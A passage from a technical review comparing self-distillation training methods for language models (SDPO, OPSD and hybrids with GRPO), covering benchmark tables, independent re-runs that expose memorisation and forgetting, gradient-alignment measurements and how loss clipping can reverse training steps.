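| Error report or successful rollout | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| The same, plus the student's own attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

The successful rollouts came from the student, so they existed only for problems it had solved at least once in the current group of eight. When all eight rollouts failed, error reports were the only help the self-teacher had. Adding error reports to the successful rollouts barely changed the self-teacher's accuracy but raised the student's by almost six points. Error reports can evidently improve the training signal on a problem with no successful rollouts, even without enabling the self-teacher to solve it. The self-teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a student will learn from it.

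Showing the self-teacher the student's own attempt made things worse. The self-teacher's new program produced the same result as the attempt in 30% of cases, compared with 10% when it didn't see the attempt. The trained student's next-token predictions also became less varied. Their entropy, which measures how widely they spread over different tokens, was 0.23 instead of 0.38.

### Can the student outgrow its teacher?

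In the programming trial, the student ended up solving 48.8% of the problems without any hints in its prompt, more than the 42.5% solved by the initial self-teacher. Hübotter and colleagues call this bootstrapping. The self-teacher's weights follow the student's, so one possible explanation is that each improvement in the student produces a better teacher, which improves the student further. Snell and colleagues had expected the teacher's performance to limit the student's in context distillation.

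The researchers tested this by varying how they updated the self-teacher's weights. The table gives the best score in the first 90 steps and the average over those steps, with standard errors from three runs. The trust-region teacher averages the log-probabilities of the initial and current models.

| Self-teacher | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Current student, no regularisation | 36.1 ± 1.6% | 29.8 ± 1.3% |
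| Frozen at the start | 48.8 ± 0.7% | 44.4 ± 0.2% |
| Exponential moving average | 49.3 ± 0.3% | 45.3 ± 0.2% |
| Trust-region | 50.6 ± 0.9% | 45.6 ± 0.2% |

Letting the teacher improve instead of freezing it raised the best score by 0.5 or 1.8 points, depending on the method. With three runs each, either difference could be due to chance. The gain in average accuracy, about one point, is clearer and suggests slightly faster learning. Keeping the teacher identical to the student worked much worse than freezing the teacher, and that run eventually diverged.

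Most of the rise from 27.9% therefore doesn't depend on the teacher's weights improving. A student with a frozen teacher also passed the initial self-teacher's 42.5%, probably because the teacher's prompts still improved. As the student solved more problems, more of these prompts contained a successful rollout, so the same weights could make better predictions. The 42.5% is also the self-teacher's score with a single hint, while the student accumulated corrections over about twenty visits to each problem.

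In both explanations, the new information comes from the program that runs the tests. The test results show which of the model's attempts worked, and self-distillation stores that information in the model. The student outperformed its initial teacher on a fixed set of problems that it had practised repeatedly, which is weaker evidence for bootstrapping than a gain on new problems would be.

### Science and tool use

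The science and tool-use experiments kept training and test questions apart. The science questions were undergraduate-level multiple choice, with four options each. For tool use, the model had to turn a request into the right call to a piece of software. These experiments had no error reports, so the self-teacher received only successful rollouts.

Hübotter and colleagues gave each method five hours on the same hardware and reported the best test score it reached in that time, as avg@16:

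| | Qwen3-8B: start | GRPO | SDPO | Olmo3-7B: start | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 41.2 | 74.5 | 80.9 | 22.8 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 37.7 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 30.8 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 16.2 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 58.9 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 36.7 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 57.5 | 67.7 | 68.5 | 39.3 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

Olmo3-7B-Instruct is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. SDPO scored higher than GRPO in seven of the ten comparisons and averaged about three points higher across all ten, with answers less than a third as long. In mathematics, by contrast, Kim, Luo and colleagues found that self-distillation could shorten answers while making them less accurate (*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*).

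The largest gap, 23 points for Olmo3 in chemistry, depends on how the researchers tuned GRPO. For each method, the table uses the same training settings across all tasks. When the researchers chose settings for this model and task, GRPO reached 67.7%, which roughly halves the gap. SDPO matched that score after 50 minutes. Because these are the best scores within five hours, they don't show whether a model got worse later in the run.

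### Training on a single hard question

Because SDPO can learn from error reports before any rollout succeeds, Hübotter and colleagues also used it to search for the answer to one question at a time, which they call *test-time self-distillation*. The model writes 16 programs, receives a report on each, updates its weights and repeats the process until a program passes.

The test of self-distillation used 19 LiveCodeBench problems for which a set of 64 samples from Qwen3-8B contained a correct program less than half the time. For nine of these, classed as very hard, it did so less than 3% of the time. Self-distillation was compared with continued sampling from the unchanged model, and with a long conversation in which the unchanged model could see the feedback on its earlier attempts. The oldest feedback was dropped when the prompt was full.

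| Solved within 2,750 attempts | SDPO | Repeated sampling | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 problems | 78% | 72.3% | 68.4% |
| The nine very hard problems | 53.2% | 41.5% | 35.6% |

On the very hard problems, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as the alternatives to reach a 22% chance of success. Its advantage was smaller on average: counting every failed run as 2,750 attempts, SDPO took 1,739 attempts on these problems and repeated sampling took 2,180. Results varied greatly between problems, and SDPO was slower than sampling on eight of the 19. On one problem, SDPO needed 24 attempts on average and sampling needed 327, while on another SDPO needed 280 and sampling 134.

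The baseline for the very hard problems is also unreliable. The researchers estimated it from 2,944 samples per problem. For four of the nine problems they report the same average, 1,466 attempts, which is what a single success among 2,944 samples would give. The other five had no successes. The 41.5% in the table therefore depends on four chance successes. The comparison also leaves out every problem that none of the three methods solved.

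Even so, SDPO solved every problem that either alternative solved, and one that neither did. Its fastest run on that problem took 321 attempts to find a solution. The only aim here is to answer the question used in training, so memorisation is not a problem. However, this use of SDPO does require a program that can recognise a right answer.

### The re-run on new programming problems

In the main programming trial, by contrast, memorisation could explain the result. All the tests for a problem check the same specification, so a program that passes half of them will usually pass the rest. A model could improve its score by learning to program or by learning solutions to those 131 problems, and the trial can't distinguish between the two. Hübotter and colleagues described their arrangement of the tests openly and compared it to the public and private tests on coding sites.

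Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems in half and trained on one half. Using the published settings, they trained three models for 200 steps and repeated each run four times. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed from its starting value.

| Model | SDPO: training problems, same tests | SDPO: training problems, new tests | SDPO: new problems | GRPO: new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
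| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The re-run confirms the original result early in training. After 80 steps, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training problems with all three models, and most of its gain carried over to tests the models hadn't trained on. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 44.1% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO on those tests. SDPO's lead lasted on Olmo, but on both Qwen3 models GRPO kept improving and overtook it after about 160 steps.

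On new problems, SDPO lowered the accuracy of all three models, though only very slightly for Qwen3-14B. GRPO raised it slightly for all three. With GRPO, Qwen3-8B gained about 25 points on the training problems but under four on the new ones, so most of this gain was also specific to the training problems.

The re-run also casts some doubt on whether SDPO's lead keeps growing with model size. After 80 steps, the lead on new tests for the training problems was 2.9 points at eight billion parameters and 1.2 at fourteen billion. These results give no sign of further growth, but they don't establish a decline either, because scores varied by one or two points between runs.

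Another symptom of memorisation is a loss of variety. Adhinarta and colleagues sampled eight programs per training problem from Qwen3-14B and counted the distinct abstract syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without details such as spacing. After 200 training steps, the model trained with SDPO produced fewer distinct programs per problem than the one trained with GRPO. A model's tendency to settle on one good solution as it improves can't fully explain this difference, because GRPO had the higher accuracy on these problems by then.

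The main weakness of the re-run is its small training set, half of LiveCodeBench version 6, or about 65 problems. In 200 steps the model saw each problem almost a hundred times, and with so much repetition nearly any method might memorise them. An independent comparison in *MulFeRL* used 4,000 mathematics problems for training and eight separate benchmarks for testing. Qwen2.5-7B-Base had a mean score of 30.2% before training, 38.8% after SDPO and 39.6% after GRPO. SDPO also raised scores on benchmarks outside mathematics, including MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, where the score rose from 45.1% to 50.9%.

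That result shows SDPO can raise accuracy on new problems, though it still didn't beat GRPO. The starting model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so part of both methods' gains may come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

More training data doesn't guarantee a gain either. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VASPO*, used OPSD to train two models on 103,000 mathematics problems, and each model's average accuracy fell. Both models had already been trained to follow instructions, unlike the model in *MulFeRL*.

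Hübotter and colleagues published the SDPO paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They appear not to have replied publicly to the re-run.

### Losses in other subjects

Adhinarta and colleagues also repeated the science and tool-use experiments with Qwen3-8B. After training the model on one subject, they tested it on all five. The first two columns of numbers give its accuracy on new questions in the training subject after 200 steps, and the last two give the average change in the other four subjects, in percentage points.

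| Training subject | SDPO, same subject | GRPO, same subject | SDPO, other subjects | GRPO, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 52.5% | 51.0% | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 77.7% | 68.9% | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 73.5% | 76.2% | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 73.1% | 72.4% | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 53.5% | 66.3% | +0.9 | −2.1 |

SDPO's gains in science held up on new questions from the training subject. In chemistry, it raised the model's score from 41.3% to 77.7% and stayed well ahead of GRPO. Averaged over all five subjects, SDPO and GRPO scored about the same, at 66.1% and 67.0%. In tool use, SDPO finished below its starting score of 57.9%, although the original trial had reported 68.5%. Part of this difference may be because the original figure is the best score during training, while the re-run's figure is the score at the end.

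The losses elsewhere were large. After SDPO training on biology, accuracy in materials science fell from 59.0% to 32.6%, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Training on physics cut tool-use accuracy from 57.9% to 12.5%, though that figure varied widely between runs. *Denser ≠ Better*, a 2026 paper on training a model on one task after another, also found much more forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO.

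The learning rate could explain some of this. In the science and tool-use runs, SDPO's rate was ten times as high as GRPO's, so each of its steps could change the weights much more. Adhinarta and colleagues took SDPO's rate from the original paper and used a lower one for GRPO because it was unstable at the higher rate. But running SDPO at the lower rate would have shown how much of the damage comes from the method itself. The learning rate can't explain the programming result, where SDPO used the lower rate and still lost accuracy on new problems.

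### What the gradients show

The theory in the previous section gives a condition for self-distillation to work: if the self-teacher is close to the optimal teacher, a step towards it is also a step towards higher reward. Adhinarta and colleagues tested a consequence of this. Let J(θ) be a model's expected reward on held-out problems and g the direction of a training step. For a small step of size η,

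J(θ + ηg) − J(θ) ≈ η · ⟨∇J(θ), g⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. The researchers report the cosine of that angle. It is 1 if the training step points in the direction that raises held-out reward fastest, 0 if the two directions are perpendicular, and negative if a small step would lower the reward.

To measure it, they ran each training method with a learning rate of zero, so that the model stayed at its starting weights while they collected gradients. For ∇J, they used the GRPO gradient on held-out problems. They averaged everything over four runs. For programming, the cosines were:

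| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.121 ± 0.011 | −0.167 ± 0.063 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.070 ± 0.042 | +0.013 ± 0.112 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.422 ± 0.091 | +0.062 ± 0.028 |

SDPO was less aligned than GRPO in every comparison, and on Qwen3-8B its cosine was negative. In mathematics, six variants of OPSD were tested on each of four Qwen3 models, and all 24 cosines were negative, between −0.205 and −0.067. GRPO with thinking mode off had a positive cosine on all four models, though it was clearly above zero only on the two largest. On Olmo, neither OPSD's cosine nor GRPO's could be distinguished from zero.

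Self-distillation gave a steady training signal. The researchers measured noise as the variance of the gradient across the four runs, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. It was at most 0.05 for SDPO and OPSD and between about 2 and 4.1 for GRPO, so a self-distillation gradient is nearly the same whichever rollouts the model samples. Low noise makes training efficient if the gradient points in the right direction, but doesn't ensure that it does.

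The same noise figures show that the reference gradients are themselves noisy, which weakens the measurement. If four gradients had nothing in common, the squared length of their average would be about a quarter of their own, and the noise figure would be about 4. The GRPO gradients used as the reference in mathematics have values between 3.4 and 3.7 on the Qwen3 models and 4.0 on Olmo, so they are mostly noise. The programming reference is less noisy, with values of about 2 on Qwen3-8B and Olmo and 3.2 on Qwen3-14B. Noise pulls a measured cosine towards zero, so the small values are little guide to how strong the true alignment is. A rough correction for Qwen3-8B in programming would move SDPO from −0.17 to about −0.23 and GRPO from +0.12 to about +0.32. The 24 negative results for OPSD also aren't independent, because all six variants on a model share one noisy reference.

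A cosine measured at the starting weights has further limits. The formula holds only for a small step, but training takes hundreds of steps, and both gradients change along the way. The optimiser also rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so even the first step doesn't follow the measured direction exactly.

In the researchers' own results, the cosine at the start of training predicted the final outcome poorly. SDPO's cosine was slightly positive on Olmo, where it later lost 9.9 points on new problems, and negative on Qwen3-8B, where it lost only 2.5. With OPSD, the cosine on Qwen3-8B was −0.16 when the self-teacher used thinking mode, yet training raised the student's average score with thinking mode off from 19.3% to 33.1% on the same competition problems that had supplied the reference gradient. The researchers attribute that gain to the teacher's thinking mode rather than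 to the reference solution. The measurements are still good evidence against the claim that self-distillation approximates a policy gradient at the start of training.

### Combining self-distillation with GRPO

GRPO's signal is noisy but tied to the reward, while the self-teacher's is steady but can point in the wrong direction. Hübotter and colleagues tried a weighted average of the two advantages:

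A = λ · A(GRPO) + (1 − λ) · A(SDPO)

With λ = 0.9, the mixture did much better than SDPO alone on Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, but slightly worse on stronger models. The researchers concluded that GRPO's cruder signal can worsen a strong model's performance, but they measured this on the training problems, where SDPO has its advantage. The re-run suggests that the mixture might do better than SDPO alone on new problems.

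Other hybrids split the rollouts between the two methods. In *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026), failed rollouts go to self-distillation if there is information for the self-teacher, and the rest go to GRPO. As the model improves and fails less often, more rollouts go to GRPO. *I-SDPO* (2026) assigns whole groups instead. A group goes to GRPO if any of its rollouts succeeds, and to self-distillation only if all of them fail and a reference answer is available.

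Suppose two of eight rollouts pass. The first method sends the six failures to self-distillation, while *I-SDPO* uses all eight for GRPO. The reasoning for the latter is that a group with both successes and failures already shows which answers earn reward, so training needn't rely on the self-teacher. When all eight fail, GRPO provides no signal, so none is lost by using self-distillation instead.

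Self-distillation may help even when it is used on only a small share of rollouts. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a model that learns to write software tests that reveal bugs. The model used self-distillation on only 8 to 12% of its rollouts, all of which had partly succeeded. It scored higher than with GRPO alone, but this was the score during training, and training scores proved misleading for SDPO.

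Another approach uses the reward to determine whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the self-teacher only to adjust by how much. *Self-Distilled RLVR* does this with GRPO's advantages. VASPO, a method by Wu and colleagues, does it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second model, the *critic*, to predict from an unfinished answer whether the student will succeed. A token's advantage is the final reward minus this prediction. In VASPO, the critic and the self-teacher both receive the reference solution, but the critic still predicts how the student will do without it.

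Suppose the critic predicts a 40% chance of success and the answer turns out to be right. A token's advantage is then 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the self-teacher gives that token a much higher probability than the student does, VASPO multiplies the advantage by at most 1.2, raising it to no more than 0.72. If the self-teacher gives it a much lower probability, the multiplier is at least 0.8, so the advantage stays at or above 0.48. If the answer is wrong, the advantage is −0.4 and the self-teacher has no influence on it. A misleading self-teacher can therefore make an update too large or too small, but can't reverse it.

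On six mathematics benchmarks, VASPO beat PPO by 2.6 points on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 1.8 points on a seven-billion-parameter Olmo3 model. Both models had lost accuracy under OPSD alone. Some of the improvement may come from VASPO's critic, which sees the reference solution, unlike PPO's. Wu and colleagues found that the solution improved the critic's predictions most towards the end of an answer, whereas the self-teacher differed most from the student near the beginning.

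## Experiments that change or remove what the teacher sees

OPSD's self-teacher reads a worked solution to the problem that the student is attempting. Zhao and colleagues compare this to a person who fails a problem, studies the answer and works out where the attempt went wrong. Explaining a correct solution is usually easier than finding one, so a model that can't solve a problem might still understand its solution well enough to guide a copy of itself that sees only the question. They call this *rationalisation*. In several experiments, however, giving the teacher a solution to a different problem, or no solution, did not remove most of OPSD's gains, though we would expect it to if rationalisation accounted for them.

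### OPSD's results in competition mathematics

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on OpenThoughts, a set of mathematics problems with written-out reasoning, and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. The table gives the average score across the three competitions (avg@12, thinking mode on).

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on the solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
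|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

OPSD used much less compute than GRPO, sampling one rollout of at most 1,024 tokens per problem instead of eight of up to 16,000. But its gain was large only on the smallest model. The "best" columns also overstate both methods' performance, because they take the highest score on each competition from several points in training, and each competition has only 30 problems. Zhao and colleagues add that training for more than 100 steps can make performance collapse.

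Zhao and colleagues turned thinking mode on only for the teacher because this setup produced the largest differences on mathematical tokens and the best scores. The original experiments therefore don't separate the effects of the teacher's two advantages, seeing the solution and using thinking mode.

### Swapping and removing the solution

Adhinarta and colleagues varied the two advantages independently. Their student always wrote with thinking mode off. The teacher received the problem's own solution, another problem's solution or none, with thinking mode either on or off. They trained each version four times. For Qwen3-8B, the average scores on the same three competitions were:

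| Teacher's thinking mode | Solution shown to the teacher | Student tested with thinking off | Student tested with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 19.3 | 63.1 |
| On | The problem's own | 33.1 | 65.0 |
| On | Another problem's | 33.2 | 65.1 |
| On | None | 44.6 | 65.3 |
| Off | The problem's own | 19.5 | 64.6 |
| Off | Another problem's | 19.1 | 64.9 |
| Off | None | 20.4 | 64.5 |

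When the student was tested with thinking on, as in the original paper, all six versions gained one or two points and finished within a point of each other, so that test can't distinguish between explanations. With the student's thinking off, its score depended mostly on whether the teacher had thinking on. Turning on the teacher's thinking raised the student's score by 7.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 22.9 at four billion, 17.3 at eight billion and 28.9 at fourteen billion. Giving the teacher another problem's solution instead of the correct one changed the score by about two points on the smallest model and by 0.2 or less on the others. On Qwen3-8B, the student scored 11.5 points higher when a thinking teacher had no solution than when it had the correct one.

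With thinking mode off, students of a thinking teacher often wrote a long first-person exploration, then a marker that closes a block of thinking, then a tidy solution. The marker appeared in up to 70% of answers, even though the prompt had already closed the block, and answers grew to between 2.7 and 5.8 times their original length. Ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's reasoning traces had a similar effect on accuracy, raising Qwen3-8B's thinking-off score to 50.0%, higher than any version of OPSD in the table.

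Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found the same pattern on five competitions with three training runs per condition. After 100 steps, students scored higher if their thinking teacher had not seen the solution than if it had. The difference was 1.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 at four billion and 8.6 at eight billion, and only the 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. After 20 steps, students whose teacher had seen the solution were ahead by one or two points, so the solution may help briefly at the start. They call the effect *reasoning arbitrage*, because a model in one mode teaches the same model in another.

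### What the teacher can do with a solution

Rationalisation requires a teacher that can use the solution and identify where the student's attempt goes wrong. Qiu and Agarwal tested each ability separately by having the teacher write its own text, which it never does during OPSD training.

The teacher could use the solution when it was given one. On hard problems selected because Qwen3-4B had failed them in all of 12 attempts, the teacher's new attempts solved 1% from the problem alone and 64% with the solution in its prompt. Giving it the solution to a different problem made almost no difference. Some of the improvement came from copying, since a third of the audited improved answers closely reproduced the supplied text. The solution also helped the teacher recover from mistakes. When Qwen3-4B continued an attempt that already contained an error, it reached a valid solution 88.5% of the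 time with the supplied solution and 66% without it.

The teacher was much worse at recognising errors. Qiu and Agarwal showed it the start of an attempt and asked whether everything so far was correct. With the solution in its prompt, it flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained a mistake, depending on model size. The two larger models flagged fewer mistakes with the solution than without it. A teacher can evidently reach the right answer by starting again from the solution, without noticing the mistake in the attempt.

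A model's probabilities might reflect an error that the model doesn't mention in words, and OPSD trains only on the probabilities. Qiu and Agarwal therefore also checked whether the KL divergence between teacher and student was larger on wrong attempts than on right ones. In most settings, the divergence distinguished wrong attempts from right ones little better than chance. This measure averages over hundreds of tokens, so it could miss a useful signal at a few of them.

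### Giving teacher and student the same mode

If OPSD mainly passes on thinking mode, its gains should vanish when teacher and student use the same mode. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this on three Qwen3 models in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*. The table gives the average score on four competitions. In every row, the teacher had the full solution.

| Student's mode in training | Teacher's mode | Mode in the test | Before | After |
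|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | Off | 15.8 | 19.6 |
| Off | On | On | 53.5 | 56.2 |
| Off | Off | Off | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| On | On | On | 53.5 | 50.7 |
| On | Off | On | 53.5 | 36.6 |

Accuracy rose only when the teacher used thinking mode and the student did not. It fell slightly when both used the same mode, and by 17 points when only the student used thinking mode. In that last setup, removing the solution from the teacher's input made little difference. The student scored 55.4% with thinking on, compared with 56.2% when the teacher had the solution. The gain with thinking off was much smaller than in Adhinarta and colleagues' runs, perhaps because Li and colleagues used one fifth of OPSD's original learning rate.

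They found small matched-mode gains when they shortened the student's rollouts to 256 tokens. With these shorter rollouts, scores averaged over five models rose 0.9 points when the teacher was given the full solution, but fell 0.7 points when it was given an unrelated solution and 3.7 when it was given only the final answer. This is weak evidence that the right solution helps, because each condition had only one training run. Whether the final answer is correct seems to matter even less. When they gave Qwen3-1.7B's teacher deliberately wrong final answers, the student scored 42.2% or 40.8%, depending on how they chose the wrong answers. It scored 39.9% with correct answers and 34.0% before training.

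Other researchers, however, report large gains with thinking mode off for both teacher and student. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026), Qwen3-8B's average on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 59.5% when the teacher saw the correct solution, and to 67.6% when it saw a solution to another problem. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026), the same model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.5% to 45.0% with the correct solution and to 55.8% with solutions to other problems. These gains can't come from a thinking teacher, because there was none, and in both papers the correct solution helped less than solutions to other problems. A likely cause is a detail of the loss.

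### How clipping can reverse a training step

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, worked out what the student is trained towards when OPSD clips its loss. Write p for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's. Under forward KL, token v contributes

c(v) = q(v) · log[q(v) / p(v)]

and clipping replaces any contribution above a threshold τ with τ. Let C be the set of clipped tokens and Q the teacher's total probability for them. Clipped terms have no gradient. The remaining terms give the logit z(v) of each token the gradient

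∂L/∂z(v) = (1 − Q) · p(v) − q(v), if v is not clipped

∂L/∂z(v) = (1 − Q) · p(v), if v is clipped

Ordinary forward KL towards some target r has the gradient p(v) − r(v). Setting the two equal shows which target the clipped loss is really using:

r(v) = q(v) + Q · p(v), if v is not clipped

r(v) = Q · p(v), if v is clipped

These values add up to one, so r is a probability distribution. The target for a clipped token is only a fraction Q of the student's current probability, so training makes the token less likely. A token's contribution can exceed a positive threshold only if the teacher gives the token more probability than the student does. Clipping therefore lowers the probability of the tokens that the teacher favours most strongly. This happens because each term that still has a gradient raises the probability of its own token, and a clipped token has no such term to offset the resulting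 fall in its own probability.

The earlier example with Python's `range`, in which the self-teacher favours the closing bracket, shows the effect.

| Next token | Student | Self-teacher | Contribution | Target with clipping | Reversed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| `)` | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.59 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| `-` | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Only the bracket exceeds the threshold, so Q is 0.7 and its target is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The student started at 0.3 and the teacher is at 0.7, so the clipped step moves the student the wrong way. (The last column belongs to a method described below.)

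The threshold determines how often this happens. Suppose the teacher raises the probability of "wait" from 0.001 to 0.01, which adds a term of 0.023 to the loss. With a threshold of 0.05, the term keeps its gradient and the student learns to write "wait" more often. With a threshold of 0.0000001, the term is clipped and training makes "wait" less likely. A threshold that small clips nearly every token to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does, whereas 0.05 clips only large disagreements about fairly likely tokens.

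Zhao and colleagues don't report the threshold they used, and say only that they didn't tune it. Later work under the name OPSD has used very different values. Li and colleagues used 0.05, as did Qiu and Agarwal, while He and colleagues used 0.0000001. Shrestha and Tessier used 0.0000001 when the teacher's thinking mode was off and 0.06 when it was on.

These choices may explain the conflicting results. With thinking mode off for both teacher and student, He and colleagues found large gains at the tiny threshold, as did Shrestha and Tessier. At a threshold of 0.05, Li and colleagues found a small loss, and Qiu and Agarwal found no lasting gain. The studies also differ in rollout length and training data, so a direct test would have to vary only the threshold. Without the threshold value used in the original OPSD experiments, it is unclear how much clipping contributed to their results. Those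 experiments also used a thinking teacher, which can raise scores without any reversal.

### Training the student away from the teacher

He et al. compared the loss with and without clipping, keeping thinking mode off. Without clipping, the students moved closer to the teacher and got worse. Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%, and its answers shrank from 3,900 tokens to 2,500. With clipping at the tiny threshold, the students moved away from the teacher and improved. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, and its answers grew from 5,800 tokens to about 13,200.

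Their explanation is that a model with a solution in its prompt has less need to explore and check. A student that imitates it reasons less, and a student that moves away from it reasons more. To test this, they replaced the teacher with a deliberately reversed target:

r(v) ∝ p(v) · [p(v) / q(v)]ⁿ

Tokens to which the student assigns a higher probability than the teacher does become more likely, and n sets how strongly. The last column of the table above uses n = 1. At that strength, Qwen3-8B reached 62.9% after 40 steps, but its answers kept getting longer. By step 60, every answer hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens before finishing, and the score was zero. A weaker reversal, with n = 0.1, worked better, and the best Qwen3-8B checkpoint scored 73.8%.

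Reversal worked almost as well when the teacher's solution belonged to a different problem. Even at n = 1, Qwen3-8B reached 71.5% after 30 steps. The relevant and irrelevant solutions also changed the teacher's predictions in similar ways. When both noticeably affected a token, they did so in the same direction more than 91% of the time.

The experiment has one training seed, and He and colleagues chose the best checkpoints using AIME 2024's 30 problems. The gains do extend beyond those problems. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B rose from 19.4% to 60.4%, and it improved by 10.9 points on a science benchmark and 5.5 on a logic one. But all these scores are with thinking mode off. Turning it on raises AIME 2024 scores further with no training at all, according to Zhao and colleagues' measurements:

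| Model | Untrained, thinking off | After reversal, thinking off | Untrained, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.4% | 41.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.1% | 73.8% | 75.8% |

The two groups sampled answers with slightly different settings, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, 73.8% is a large improvement only compared with a mode in which Qwen3-8B doesn't use an ability it already has.

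He et al. conclude that privileged teachers are "thinking switches" that control how much a student reasons. That fits models that had been reasoning too briefly, but moving away from the teacher doesn't always help. Li et al. trained ten models with the teacher and student in the same mode, and turned thinking on where a model had the option. With 1,024-token rollouts, eight of the models diverged further from the teacher during training, and five of those eight lost accuracy. Longer answers don't guarantee a large improvement either. When the teacher in He et al. saw only a final answer that matched the student's, reversal made Qwen3-1.7B write up to the token limit but added less than two points.

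They also found that showing a stronger teacher the solutions can make it less effective. When a four-billion-parameter model taught Qwen3-1.7B by ordinary on-policy distillation, the student averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks if the teacher saw only the problems, and 51.2% if it also saw the solutions.

### When the content of the context matters

The teacher's context can change the outcome greatly even if the correct answer in it does not. Ichihara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off for both roles, giving its teacher a different text in each run. Its scores on AIME 2024 were:

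| Text shown to the teacher | Student's score |
|---|---|
| (before training) | 23.2% |
| The problem's own solution | 30.8% |
| Solutions to various other mathematics problems | 31.5% |
| One algebra example, the same throughout | 35.8% |
| The same example with an error that changes its answer | 36.0% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% |
| The correct final answer alone | 18.7% |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 5.2% |
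| Nothing but the problem | 1.2% |

Showing the teacher a single faulty algebra example worked better than showing it the correct solution to every problem, while a trivial or off-topic example did harm. Each row is one training run, so the small differences may be noise, but the collapses are far too large to be noise. The collapse in the last row is odd because, as Qiu and Agarwal point out, a teacher with the same weights, mode and input as the student makes identical predictions, so training has nothing to change at first. The loss may have amplified small differences in the prompt or the computation and so caused the collapse.

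Showing the teacher the correct solution did sometimes help. Shrestha and Tessier compared thinking teachers with and without it. For students trained on mathematics, the solution improved the four-billion-parameter model's results on three competitions and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's on two. At eight billion parameters it gave no consistent benefit. When the smallest model was trained on science questions, removing the solution raised its score on all three science benchmarks. These results, too, come from one run per condition, and they conflict with Qiu and Agarwal's finding that the solution held the four-billion-parameter model back.

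Shrestha and Tessier also measured how much the solution changes the teacher. With T for the teacher's probabilities with the solution, N for its probabilities without it and S for the student's,

log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S)

The first bracket is the effect of the solution, and the second is the effect of all other differences between teacher and student, mainly thinking mode. For Qwen3-8B at the start of training, the solution accounted for 46% of the total difference in mathematics and 39% in science. So the teacher's predictions depend on the solution, but this did not reliably improve the student.

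A full solution may be the wrong kind of help for the teacher. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a large model rewrite each solution as a short hint that named a strategy, described how to frame the problem or gave only the problem's category. The hints averaged between 18 and 39 tokens, compared with 657 for the solutions. In the main runs, the best kind of hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points at four billion parameters and 1.6 at eight billion, though the best kind differed between the two sizes. At 1.7 billion, the full solution did best. On the two larger models, showing the teacher only the final answer scored within 0.2 points of showing it the full solution.

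These margins are small and come from the best of eight checkpoints on each competition. Three runs with different seeds did confirm an average gain for the framing and category hints at both larger sizes. But the teacher had thinking mode on while the student had it off, and the main comparison doesn't include a teacher without a hint. The hints may have helped mostly by interfering less with what the student was already learning from the thinking teacher.

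Feedback on the student's own attempt has a clearer advantage over a reference solution. A reference solution shifts the teacher's predictions even at steps the student got right, while a step-by-step critique can change them only where the reasoning fails. In an experiment with a frozen critic model, self-distillation from such critiques scored 5.3 points higher than from reference solutions and 16.1 points higher than GRPO. Critiques also contain information about the attempt that a reference solution lacks, which agrees with Hübotter and colleagues' finding that error reports improved SDPO.

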